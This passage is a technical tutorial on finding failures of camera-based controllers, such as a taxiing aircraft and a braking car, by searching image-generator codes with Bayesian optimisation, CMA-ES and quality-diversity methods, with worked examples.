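The extra freedom matters more for failures. The falsification step found collisions in 3,498 groups. In all but a few hundred of them, even full braking comes too late, so the sun makes no difference. In the remaining groups, a collision might depend on the sun's altitude changing from frame to frame. The network may overestimate a distance of 40 m at one sun altitude and a distance of 20 m at another. Switching between the two would then delay braking throughout the approach, while either altitude alone would delay it only briefly.

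Checking whether a failure depends on flicker takes only 91 rollouts for a given starting state, one at each constant sun angle from 0 to 90 degrees in one-degree steps. If any of them ends in a collision, the failure does not depend on flicker. If none does, the collision probably requires a moving sun, which gives an engineer much less reason to change the controller.

### Measuring temporal coherence

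The simplest measure, the difference between successive images, is misleading for a moving vehicle because the picture ought to change. Motion compensation removes the expected part. For each pixel $x$ of the new image, a program works out where the same point of the scene appeared in the previous image, written $w_t(x)$, and compares the two brightness values:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{|V_t|}\sum_{x\in V_t}\big|\,I_{t+1}(x) - I_t(w_t(x))\,\big|.$$

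Here $V_t$ contains the pixels visible in both images. The positions can come from the camera's known motion or from software that estimates movement between images. This works well at 20 frames a second. It works poorly for the taxiing aircraft, which travels 5 m between images of only 8 × 16 pixels, so there is little to match.

A generator allows another comparison that needs no motion compensation:

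$$D_t = \big\|\,G(s_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) - G(s_{t+1}, z_t)\,\big\|.$$

The effect of a code change can be measured by generating two images of the new state, one with the new code and one with the old, and comparing them. Any difference comes from the code alone. This requires generating one extra image per frame, and a search can add the difference to the failure score as a penalty. However, a constant code always gets a penalty of zero, even when it freezes dashed markings that should move.

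Researchers who build video generators mostly compare whole collections of videos. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video error in the table above, passes real and generated clips through a network trained to recognise actions. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's outputs for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) clips:

$$\text{FVD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

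The score depends heavily on clip length. In tests by Skorokhodov and colleagues, a generator called DIGAN did well on 16-frame face videos, scoring 62.5, but poorly on 128-frame ones, scoring 1,824.7 as the heads drifted away. StyleGAN-V scored 47.4 and 89.3, respectively. A braking rollout has 238 frames, so a good score on 16-frame clips covers less than a second of it. Skorokhodov and colleagues also found the score very sensitive to details of data processing, which makes values from different papers hard to compare.

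FVD needs many clips, so it can help choose a generator or a rule for the codes but cannot judge the single rollout in which the controller failed. Tulyakov and colleagues used a measure that works on a single clip. It calculates features for each frame and averages the distances between the features of all pairs of frames. With features from a face-recognition network, their generated videos scored 0.201, those from two older generators scored 0.305 and 0.322, and real videos scored 0.116. For a driving scene, the features would have to describe things that should stay constant, such as the time of day or the colour of the car ahead. Scores from real drives would then show how much variation is normal, and if a failing rollout scored far above them, flicker probably caused the failure.

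## How does Bayesian optimisation choose the next code to try?

Bayesian optimisation is meant for rollouts that are slow or computationally demanding. It uses a regression model, which is fast to run, to predict the failure scores of untried codes, and chooses each new rollout based on those predictions. It is a black-box search, so it needs only the scores.

1. Run a few rollouts with codes spread evenly over the permitted range.
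2. Fit the regression model to their failure scores.
3. Pick the next code with an acquisition rule, a formula that rates how promising each untried code is.
4. Run the rollout with that code.
5. Add its score to the data, refit the model and return to step 3, until a rollout fails or the budget runs out.

### The regression model

The usual regression model is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores at any set of codes as jointly Gaussian, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between them. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

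$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big),$$

where $x$ contains all the numbers that the search may vary. Similar codes get strongly correlated scores, and the length scale $\ell_i$ sets how far variable $i$ must move before the correlation fades. A program normally picks the length scales that make the observed scores most probable.

Suppose that $n$ rollouts have given the scores $\mathbf J = (J_1,\dots,J_n)$. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances between their codes, $\mathbf k(x)$ the vector of covariances between those codes and a new code $x$, and $\mu_0$ the score expected before any rollout. The prediction for $x$ is then Gaussian, with mean and variance

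$$m(x) = \mu_0 + \mathbf k(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf J-\mu_0\mathbf 1),$$

$$s^2(x) = \sigma_f^2 - \mathbf k(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf k(x).$$

The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ can be almost zero here, because the same codes always produce the same rollout. Near a tried code, the predicted mean approaches the observed score and the predicted variance approaches zero. Far from all tried codes, the mean approaches $\mu_0$ and the variance approaches $\sigma_f^2$.

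### Two acquisition rules

A good next code may have a low predicted score, or it may lie where the prediction is very uncertain. Expected improvement combines the two by calculating how far, on average, the new score will fall below the lowest score so far, $J^*$, counting no improvement as zero:

$$\text{EI}(x) = (J^*-m)\,\Phi(u) + s\,\varphi(u), \qquad u = \frac{J^*-m}{s}.$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function and density. The search next runs the code with the largest value.

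The lower confidence bound is a simpler rule, under which the search runs the code with the smallest $m(x) - \kappa\,s(x)$. A larger $\kappa$ favours codes with uncertain predictions. Under either rule, finding the best code is itself an optimisation problem, but it only requires evaluating the regression model, so a program can compare thousands of candidates without running a rollout.

### One step by hand

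Take the taxiing aircraft with a fixed starting state. Hold one latent variable at zero and keep the other, $z$, constant throughout the rollout, so that the search has a single number to choose between −0.8 and 0.8. Three rollouts have given these invented scores:

| Code $z$ | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure score (m) | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Let the prior mean be 6 m, the prior standard deviation 2 m and the length scale 0.4. Codes 0.6 apart then have correlation 0.325, and codes 1.2 apart have correlation 0.011.

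Consider the candidate $z = 0.2$. Its correlations with the three tried codes are 0.135, 0.882 and 0.607. Multiplying them by the inverse of the correlation matrix gives the weights −0.133, 0.814 and 0.344. The observed scores differ from the prior mean by +1, −2 and −1, so

$$m = 6 - 0.133(1) + 0.814(-2) + 0.344(-1) = 3.90,$$

$$s^2 = 4\,\big[1 - (0.135(-0.133) + 0.882(0.814) + 0.607(0.344))\big] = 0.36.$$

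The standard deviation is 0.60 m. The lowest score so far is 4, so $u = 0.17$ and the expected improvement is 0.104 × 0.569 + 0.604 × 0.393 = 0.30 m. The same calculation for other candidates gives:

| Candidate $z$ | Mean $m$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Expected improvement | $m - 2s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 5.45 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 4.03 |
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 3.16 |
| 0.2 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
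| 0.3 | 4.09 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 5.49 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 3.73 |

The predicted score is lowest at 0.1, but expected improvement picks 0.2, where the prediction is nearly as low and much less certain. The lower confidence bound with $\kappa = 2$ picks 0.3.

Suppose the search tries the code 0.2 and gets a score of 3.2 m. Refitting the model with the same length scale lowers its prediction at 0.3 from 4.09 to 3.28 m and the standard deviation there from 0.71 to 0.10 m.

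The example also shows how strongly the model's predictions depend on the length scale. After only three rollouts, $m - 2s$ is above 2.5 m for every code in the range, so the model already gives failure a very low probability. If a narrow band of codes around −0.3 made the aircraft leave the runway, these rollouts would not reveal it. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) proved in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* that a positive lower bound everywhere implies safety with high probability, but only if $\kappa is suitably large and the score is as smooth as the kernel assumes. Nobody knows in advance whether the score is that smooth when the closed loop contains a neural network.

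### When planning each rollout pays off

Bayesian optimisation works best with few variables and slow rollouts. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), where a simulator rendered the images, one rollout took about 6 seconds on a powerful graphics card. Random search needed 145 rollouts on average to find a rare failure caused by a runway marking. That is almost 15 minutes per failure, so taking a second to choose each rollout well could easily be worthwhile.

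When a small generator replaces the simulator, choosing the next code can take longer than running the rollout. A taxiing rollout needs only 16 tiny images, and a computer can run many rollouts at once. But the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of rollouts, so going from 200 rollouts to 2,000 makes each fit about a thousand times slower. *Search at the Cost of Sampling* (Fan, Doumont and colleagues, 2026) puts the fitting time for about 2,000 observations and 512 variables at 20 minutes or more, even on a graphics card. Random search could run a very large number of taxiing rollouts in that time.

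### Too many variables

Until recently, most researchers thought that Bayesian optimisation stopped working beyond 10 or 20 variables, because the correlation between random points shrinks quickly as variables are added. If every variable is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.5, two random points in $D$ dimensions have an average squared distance of $D/6$, and the correlation at that distance is $e^{-D/3}$. For a single taxiing code, with two variables, this is 0.51. For a sequence of 16 independent codes, with 32 variables, it is about 0.00002, so a rollout of one sequence gives almost no information about another. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) found that with 24 variables and this length scale, even 5,000 observations were practically independent under the model.

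Their remedy is to expect length scales to grow in proportion to $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of variables. The length scale for 32 variables is then four times as long as for two, and the correlation in the calculation returns to 0.51. With this one change, the standard method beat specialised ones on several real-world tasks. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) traces many earlier failures to the software, which often starts fitting the length scales from a value of 1. With many variables, the derivatives almost vanish there, so the fit makes little progress. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) reached the same diagnosis in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, and also found that methods that search locally suit such problems better.

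A sparse prior instead treats most variables as hardly mattering unless the data show otherwise. This could suit the braking car if the outcome depends only on the images around the moment when it should start braking. It suits the taxiing aircraft less well, because an error at almost any frame pushes the aircraft sideways.

#### Trust regions

A trust region is a box around the best code found so far. The search fits its model and picks new codes only inside this box, which grows while the scores improve and shrinks when they do not. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) tested trust regions on simulated systems such as a car's automatic transmission. Each method got 20 attempts per problem and up to 1,000 rollouts per attempt. On the 11 hardest problems, which had between 3 and 40 variables, standard Bayesian optimisation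 succeeded in 15.9% of attempts on average, compared with 79.55% for the version with trust regions and the lower confidence bound. On three transmission problems with 40 variables, somewhat more than a taxiing sequence has, the trust-region method found a failure in every attempt, after 225 to 300 rollouts on average, while the standard method never found one.

These experiments came before the longer length scales introduced in 2024, so the gap may be smaller now. Trust regions also did worse than the standard method on some easier problems with failures at the corners of the permitted range, because the standard method tries the edges early and a trust region may never reach them.

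#### Linear models on a sphere

In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gaussian process's flexible curve with a linear model. A plain linear model always sends the search to the edge of the range, so they first mapped the variables onto a sphere, which has no edge. With 1,000 evaluations, this method matched the best existing ones on tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables, and its fitting time grows in proportion to the number of evaluations. More flexible polynomial models did no better. One possible explanation is that 1,000 rollouts in a space of 1,000 variables are enough to find at most a promising direction, but Doumont and colleagues say the reason is still an open question.

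Fan and colleagues applied the idea directly to generators. They search only codes with a norm of exactly $\sqrt d$, the typical norm for $d$ latent variables under a Gaussian prior. This restriction allows most of the calculation to be done with closed formulas, and choosing the next code takes less than a second. In the 16,384-dimensional code of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the method found images that matched a text prompt better than those found by random sampling.

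Staying on the sphere also helps the search avoid unrealistic outputs that score well. When Fan and colleagues let other methods leave the sphere in a molecule-design task, those methods reached high scores by producing long, chemically meaningless chains of carbon atoms. A failure search that left the sphere could similarly find distorted images that no camera would record. The sphere-restricted method could also treat the 32 Gaussian variables behind an autoregressive taxiing sequence as one point on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$.

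Fan and colleagues warn that their method needs a fairly smooth score and does not suit finding a small, isolated target in a large search space. A rare failure is often such a target, unless the score starts to fall well before the failure.

### Scores with kinks and jumps

The failure score of a rollout is rarely smooth. Taking the minimum over time creates a kink wherever the moment of closest approach switches from one frame to another. A small change in the code can also make the controller behave differently, such as steering left instead of right, and the score then jumps. The regression model smooths over the jump and predicts poorly on both sides of it. A shrinking trust region helps, because a small enough box may contain no jump.

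Bayesian optimisation does just as badly when nearly all inputs get the same score, because the model then has nothing to learn from. This happens in one of the problems studied by Ramezani and colleagues, which concerns the gear a car is in at certain times, because a gear is either right or wrong. On this problem, the best version of their method succeeded in 45% of attempts, while standard Bayesian optimisation never succeeded.

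In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues had already proposed a way to handle kinks in the score. Safety requirements often combine several conditions with "and" and "or", which become a minimum and a maximum in the score. The combined score may have kinks even when the score for each condition is smooth. They fitted a separate Gaussian process to each condition, calculated a lower confidence bound for each, and combined the bounds with the same minima and maxima. In a toy problem with the score $\max(\sin w, \cos w) + 0.65$, the separate models found the minimum in about 5 steps in all 15 repeats. A single model took more than 35 steps and missed the minimum in 5 of the 15 repeats.

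They then tested controllers in simulation, repeating each experiment ten times. Their searches varied environment parameters, such as starting positions and sensor readings, not image codes. The table gives the average of the worst score found.

| System | Variables | Rollouts | Separate models | Single model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car approaching an obstacle | 100 | 250 | – | −0.0138 | −0.0067 |
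| Robot arm reaching for a target | 6 | 200 | −0.1283 | −0.1212 | – |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 5 | 200 | −0.54 | −0.39 | −0.04 |

The last row combines three conditions: how long the car takes to reach its goal, how far it strays from its start and whether its speed stays within limits. For this controller, the single model found fewer failures than random sampling, although its worst failure was more severe. The −0.04 may be a misprint for −0.44, because Ghosh and colleagues present these scores as further evidence of how badly the single model did. With a second controller, trained by a different algorithm, the single model found about as many failures as random sampling. For both controllers, separate models found far more failures than the single model or random sampling.

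The first row comes closest to a search over code sequences. The search chooses the car's reading of the obstacle's position at each of 100 time steps, much as a code sequence determines what the controller perceives at each frame. Searching all the variables worked better than reducing them to fewer dimensions. However, this controller is a simple linear formula, so its score is probably much smoother than that of a neural network reading images.

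Separate models also suit the taxiing aircraft, which can leave the runway on either side. Every rollout gives two margins, one for each edge, and the failure score is the smaller of them. Modelling each margin separately removes the kink between the two sides and requires no extra rollouts. Separating them matters most for a linear model. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, a code sequence that pushes it left lowers the failure score, and the opposite sequence, which pushes it right, may lower it too. A straight line through both scores then has no slope, even though each margin has a clear slope.

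### Finding more than one failure

Expected improvement keeps rewarding lower scores after the first failure. If the code (0.31, −0.77) sends the aircraft 1 m off the runway, the search will look nearby for a code that sends it 1.2 m off. An engineer may end up with 50 failures that all have the same cause. One remedy is to lower the rating of codes that resemble failures already found. *AutoODD* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this to find varied prompts that make a language model misbehave.

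Bayesian optimisation can also look for the whole set of failing codes instead of the lowest score. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) use a regression model to predict the probability of failure, and they choose three new tests in each round. The first is where the model is most uncertain, the second is on the predicted boundary between safe and failing inputs, and the third is in a predicted failure region. For all three, they favour inputs that are likely in normal operation, though for the first two this preference fades as the search goes on. In a search over latent codes, the prior could determine which inputs count as likely.

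Researchers used the method on a neural network that detects runways in images from X-Plane, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. This produced a map of where the detector misses the runway and an estimate of how often it does. They computed the estimate by evaluating the model on a grid of 500 × 500 points. A grid this fine is easy to evaluate with two variables but impossible with 32, so the approach suits a single constant code much better than a separate code for every frame.

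*Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2021) also maps the score across the whole range, choosing tests where the model is uncertain or has made large errors nearby. In a robot-arm task with two variables, this method had no clear advantage over evenly spaced tests for the first 10 to 30 tests chosen after an initial 50, but it usually gave a more accurate map after that. Mapping uses rollouts that a search for a single failure would not need, so it makes sense only once failures have turned up or when an engineer wants to know how common they are.

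### Generator codes in a closed loop

Each existing application leaves out part of the problem. Fan and colleagues search a generator's latent codes, but no controller acts on the images. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses Bayesian optimisation with an image generator to find a classifier's mistakes, but the classifier judges single images and doesn't control anything. Moss and colleagues test a real aviation network on one image at a time. Ghosh and colleagues close the loop but leave out the camera. These applications therefore provide only indirect evidence of how well Bayesian optimisation finds failing code sequences for a camera-based controller.

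A generator could also serve as the fast simulator in a two-simulator search. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) uses Bayesian optimisation to choose both the next input and which of several simulators to run it on, from crude and fast to accurate and slow. In the paper's tests, this found failures with less computation than using the accurate simulator alone. For the taxiing aircraft, the generator could run most rollouts and X-Plane the most promising ones. This would require matching each latent code to a scene in X-Plane, which is straightforward when the latent variable is a physical quantity such as the sun's altitude but difficult for a GAN's unlabelled codes.

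## How do evolutionary search and CMA-ES move a population of codes towards failure?

Evolutionary search keeps a group of code sequences, called a population, and repeatedly replaces the least harmful ones with altered copies of the most harmful. Like Bayesian optimisation, it is a black-box search, but it fits no regression model, so choosing the next codes takes almost no time. This suits small generators, because their rollouts are quick and many can run at once.

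### Selection, crossover and mutation

A plain evolutionary algorithm draws perhaps 40 code sequences from the prior, runs a rollout with each, and then breeds new sequences from them.

Selection picks the parents without changing the codes or their images. In a tournament, a common form of selection, the algorithm takes a few sequences at random and keeps the one with the lowest failure score.

Crossover combines codes from two parents. For a taxiing rollout with 16 images, a child might take its first 8 codes from parent A and the rest from parent B. If all rollouts start in the same state, the child repeats A's rollout up to the cut. After the cut it uses B's codes, but the aircraft is where A's codes took it, so the generator produces different images than in B's rollout. Codes that pushed B's aircraft off the runway may have little effect from A's position.

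The cut also causes a jump between codes. If the search varies the noise of the autoregressive rule instead of the codes, the jump fades, and $k$ frames after the cut the child's code differs from B's by $\rho^k$ times the original gap. With $\rho = 0.9$, about half the gap is left after seven frames. Crossover can also mix the latent variables within a single code, but a GAN's variables have no separate meanings, so the image may resemble neither parent's.

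Mutation adds a random change. Changing the code at one frame changes that image and, through the aircraft's position, all later images a little. Under a Gaussian prior, the autoregressive formula keeps mutated codes from drifting outwards if it runs from parent to child instead of from frame to frame:

$$z_{\text{child}} = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;z_{\text{parent}} + \beta\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

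A small $\beta$ alters the image slightly, while $\beta = 1$ replaces it with an unrelated one. The 40 sequences with the lowest scores among the parents and children then form the next generation. A surviving parent needs no new rollout because the same codes always give the same score.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, used these operators to fool image classifiers. They searched the codes of two GANs, one that generates handwritten digits from 100 latent variables and one that generates objects such as cars and frogs from 80. Their algorithm used tournaments of three, and its crossover swapped a middle segment between two codes. Up to 35% of the digit images and 75% of the object images counted as successful attacks. However, their definition of an attack includes images for which the classifier's top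 two answers are nearly tied, and a person may find those images just as ambiguous. The search is also open-loop, since the classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. In the taxiing example, a single bad image moves the aircraft by only about half a metre.

### How CMA-ES samples and updates

The plain algorithm mutates codes in the same random way regardless of which earlier changes worked. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) adjusts the size and direction of its changes to match those that succeeded. It represents the population by a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal N(m, \sigma^2 C)$ over the $n$ numbers the search may vary. The mean $m$ is the current best estimate, the step size $\sigma$ sets the overall spread, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets the distribution's shape. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives the full method. Each generation goes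 through the following steps.

1. Draw $\lambda$ candidates $x_k = m + \sigma y_k$, with $y_k \sim \mathcal N(0, C)$, and run a rollout with each.
2. Rank the candidates by failure score, lowest first. Write $y_{i:\lambda}$ for the step that led to the candidate in place $i$.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best half:

$$m \leftarrow m + \sigma\langle y\rangle, \qquad \langle y\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor\lambda/2\rfloor} w_i\,y_{i:\lambda}, \qquad w_i \propto \ln\tfrac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

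4. Update the step size from a running sum of the mean's recent moves, called an evolution path:

$$p_\sigma \leftarrow a_\sigma\,p_\sigma + \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\,(1-a_\sigma^2)}\;C^{-1/2}\langle y\rangle, \qquad a_\sigma = 1-c_\sigma, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma\exp\!\Big[\frac{c_\sigma\,(\|p_\sigma\|-L)}{d_\sigma\,L}\Big].$$

5. Update the covariance from a second path and from the successful steps themselves:

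$$p_c \leftarrow a_c\,p_c + \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\,(1-a_c^2)}\;\langle y\rangle, \qquad a_c = 1-c_c,$$

$$C \leftarrow (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,p_c p_c^\top + c_\mu\sum_i w_i\,y_{i:\lambda}\,y_{i:\lambda}^\top.$$

$\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_i w_i^2$ measures how many candidates effectively contribute to the average. The step size grows when the mean keeps moving the same way, because its moves add up to a long path, and shrinks when the moves cancel out and leave a short one. The path's length is compared with $L = E\|\mathcal N(0,I)\|$, roughly $\sqrt n$, which is what it would be on average if the ranking were random. The factor $C^{-1/2}$ undoes the stretching in $C$, so that path lengths are comparable in all directions.

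The default population size is $\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3\ln n\rfloor$, and the other default settings are

$$c_\sigma = \frac{\mu_{\text{eff}}+2}{n+\mu_{\text{eff}}+5}, \qquad d_\sigma = 1 + c_\sigma + 2\max\!\Big(0,\sqrt{\tfrac{\mu_{\text{eff}}-1}{n+1}}-1\Big), \qquad c_c = \frac{4+\mu_{\text{eff}}/n}{n+4+2\mu_{\text{eff}}/n},$$

$$c_1 = \frac{2}{(n+1.3)^2+\mu_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad c_\mu = \min\!\Big(1-c_1,\ 2\,\frac{\mu_{\text{eff}}-2+1/\mu_{\text{eff}}}{(n+2)^2+\mu_{\text{eff}}}\Big).$$

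Hansen's current version of CMA-ES adds negative weights for the worse half of the candidates in the covariance update, which narrows the search in the directions that led to them. It also pauses the update of $p_c$ when $p_\sigma$ is unusually long.

### One generation by hand

Take the taxiing aircraft with a fixed starting state and one constant code per rollout, so the search varies $n = 2$ numbers. The default population is then 6. Start with the mean at (0, 0) and $C = I$. Hansen suggests an initial step size of 0.3 times the width of the range, which is 0.48 for a range from −0.8 to 0.8. Suppose that six rollouts give these invented scores, already ranked:

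| Rank | Code | Step $y$ | Failure score (m) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.48, 0.36) | (1.00, 0.75) | 3.1 | 0.637 |
| 2 | (0.24, 0.48) | (0.50, 1.00) | 4.0 | 0.285 |
| 3 | (0.36, −0.12) | (0.75, −0.25) | 4.6 | 0.078 |
| 4 | (−0.12, 0.24) | (−0.25, 0.50) | 5.2 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.24, −0.48) | (−0.50, −1.00) | 6.3 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.60, 0.12) | (−1.25, 0.25) | 7.0 | 0 |

The weighted average step is (0.838, 0.743), so the mean moves to 0.48 times that, or (0.40, 0.36).

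These weights give $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 2.03$, and therefore $c_\sigma = 0.446$ and $d_\sigma = 1.446$. The path $p_\sigma$ starts at zero and becomes (0.994, 0.881). Its length is 1.33, more than the 1.25 expected under random ranking, so the step size rises from 0.48 to 0.49.

For the covariance, $c_c = 0.625$, $c_1 = 0.155$ and $c_\mu = 0.058$. The path $p_c$ becomes (1.106, 0.981), and the update without negative weights gives

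$$C = 0.787\,I + 0.155\begin{pmatrix}1.22 & 1.08\\ 1.08 & 0.96\end{pmatrix} + 0.058\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.61\\ 0.61 & 0.65\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.02 & 0.20\\ 0.20 & 0.97\end{pmatrix}.$$

The next six codes will therefore spread more along the diagonal on which both latent variables rise together (standard deviation 0.54) than across it (0.44). If codes along this diagonal keep succeeding in later generations, the difference will grow.

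### Ranks instead of scores

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the failure scores. If the worst code in the example had scored 700 m instead of 7.0 m, the update would have been the same. Any change to the scores that preserves their ranking, such as taking logarithms of positive margins or measuring in feet, leaves the search unchanged. This helps with the kinks and jumps that cause problems for a Gaussian process, because a sudden drop from 5 m to 1 m has no more effect than a drop from 5 m to 4.9 m if the ranking is the same.

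Ranking fails when many candidates tie. Suppose the aircraft starts 9 m off the centreline and every code in the first generation lets it steer back. The smallest margin in each rollout is then the 1 m at the start, so all candidates get the same score and their ranking is arbitrary. Hansen advises treating such ties as a reason to reconsider the score. Leaving the first few seconds out of the minimum would separate the candidates, but those seconds would still need to be checked for failures.

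CMA-ES can also settle in a local minimum. A larger population makes this less likely but takes more rollouts per generation, so Hansen recommends restarting the search several times, with a larger population each time.

### What the covariance captures

When each candidate is a whole code sequence, the matrix $C$ has an entry for every pair of numbers in the sequence. A positive entry for the first latent variable at frames 7 and 8 means that its values at those two frames tend to be high or low together across candidates. Because the taxiing aircraft responds mainly to sustained errors, candidates whose neighbouring codes happen to shift together rank higher, and CMA-ES gradually adjusts $C$ to make such shifts more common.

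This can make the images more coherent, but only as a side effect. If flicker does more damage, as it might in a loop that oscillates, the entries for neighbouring frames become negative and the search produces more flicker.

A search can instead start with the right correlations if the initial $C$ contains the autoregressive rule's values $\rho^k$. According to Hansen, CMA-ES is invariant to linear changes of variables, so this should work the same way as searching the independent noise with $C = I$. In both cases the first generation is coherent, but later updates can still weaken the correlations.

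### How many variables it can handle

The learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ shrink roughly as $1/n^2$, because a larger covariance matrix takes more data to estimate. The table shows the default population size and the number of rollouts after which the original matrix has lost about 63% of its weight, calculated from the formulas above.

| Search | Variables $n$ | Population $\lambda$ | Entries in $C$ | Rollouts to replace 63% of $C$ |
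|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, one code | 2 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Taxiing, a code per frame | 32 | 14 | 1,024 | 2,300 |
| Braking, an anchor every second | 52 | 15 | 2,704 | 5,800 |
| Braking, a code per frame | 952 | 24 | 906,304 | 1.8 million |
| Video noise | 921,600 | 45 | 849 billion | 1.6 trillion |

The mean and the step size adapt much faster than this. The matrix can also learn a single dominant direction sooner, because the evolution path grows when successive moves point the same way. Hansen reports that the number of rollouts needed grows only in proportion to $n$ for scores with one such direction. The taxiing aircraft may be such a case, since its main harmful direction is the same error at every frame.

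The last row assumes noise with as many entries as a 640 × 480 colour image, a size that a video generator might need. Storing the full matrix at four bytes per entry would take 3.4 terabytes. Hansen puts the method's own computing time on an old 2.5 GHz processor at about $3(n+5)^2\times10^{-8}$ seconds per rollout, which is 41 microseconds for the 32 taxiing variables but about seven hours for the video noise.

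Diagonal variants of CMA-ES store only the variance of each variable, 921,600 numbers instead of 849 billion, and can use higher learning rates. They lose the covariances that let neighbouring frames shift together. Searching the autoregressive noise partly makes up for this, because the formula that turns noise into codes already links the frames. A diagonal matrix can then represent which moments and latent variables matter most.

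### Keeping the population within the prior

The CMA-ES formulas do not keep codes inside the range the generator was trained on. In the worked example, about a third of the next generation's codes will fall outside the box from −0.8 to 0.8.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also uses a generator with a uniformly distributed code. It assumes that for every image the camera could record, some code in the permitted range generates an image within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it. If this assumption holds, a search loses very little by staying within that range.

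The obvious remedy is to clip each stray code to the nearest permitted one and continue as usual. Hansen advises against this, because the updates assume Gaussian samples, and clipped ones can make the step size grow without limit or shrink too fast. It is safer to run the rollout with the clipped code but update the distribution with the original one, after adding a penalty:

$$J_{\text{pen}}(x) = J(x_{\text{clip}}) + \alpha\,\|x - x_{\text{clip}}\|^2.$$

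For a candidate (0.9, 0.5), the rollout uses (0.8, 0.5). If that rollout scores 2.8 m and $\alpha$ is 100, the penalised score is 3.8 m. The search can instead use unbounded Gaussian numbers and convert them to the uniform range with $\Phi$, as in the autoregressive rule for taxiing, so that no candidate can leave the box.

With a Gaussian prior and many latent variables, codes can also end up too close to the origin. If $C = I$, the expected squared norm of a candidate is $\|m\|^2 + \sigma^2 d$. With 512 latent variables, a mean of norm 10 and a step size of 0.5, the typical norm is about 15, far below the typical 22.6 for codes drawn from the prior. Rescaling each code to norm $\sqrt d$ before it enters the generator corrects this. As with clipping, the update should use the unscaled code, and a small penalty on the difference between its norm and $\sqrt d$ keeps the norm from drifting.

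A search may also add a penalty for improbable codes throughout the range, but the penalty's weight is hard to choose. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in a closed-loop search for the smallest change to a system's parameters that makes its controller fail. Adding the size of the change to the score made the search miss small changes that only just caused a violation. A two-layer search, in which CMA-ES proposes changes and a separate search looks for a violation under each, found smaller harmful changes in every problem.

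CMA-ES needs only a ranking, so it can avoid the weight. A program can rank every failing sequence ahead of every safe one, then order the safe ones by failure score and the failing ones by probability under the prior. The search then moves towards a failure first, and afterwards towards a more ordinary-looking one.

### Keeping many different failures

CMA-ES ends up with a population clustered around one failure. Quality-diversity methods instead keep the best solution of each kind. The standard one is MAP-Elites, which *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in detail. The user chooses a few descriptors, which are measurements of a rollout, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells called the archive. After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm repeats these steps:

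1. Pick solutions at random from the archive and alter them by mutation or crossover.
2. Run the new solutions and measure their scores and descriptors.
3. Put each one in its cell if the cell is empty or the new score is better than the old one.

For the taxiing aircraft, the descriptors could be which runway edge it comes closest to and the second at which this happens, which gives 2 × 16 = 32 cells. A rollout that comes within 0.9 m of the right edge at second 6 then keeps its cell even if another rollout has already left the runway on the left. Descriptors taken from the images, such as their average brightness, would help separate failures with different visual causes.

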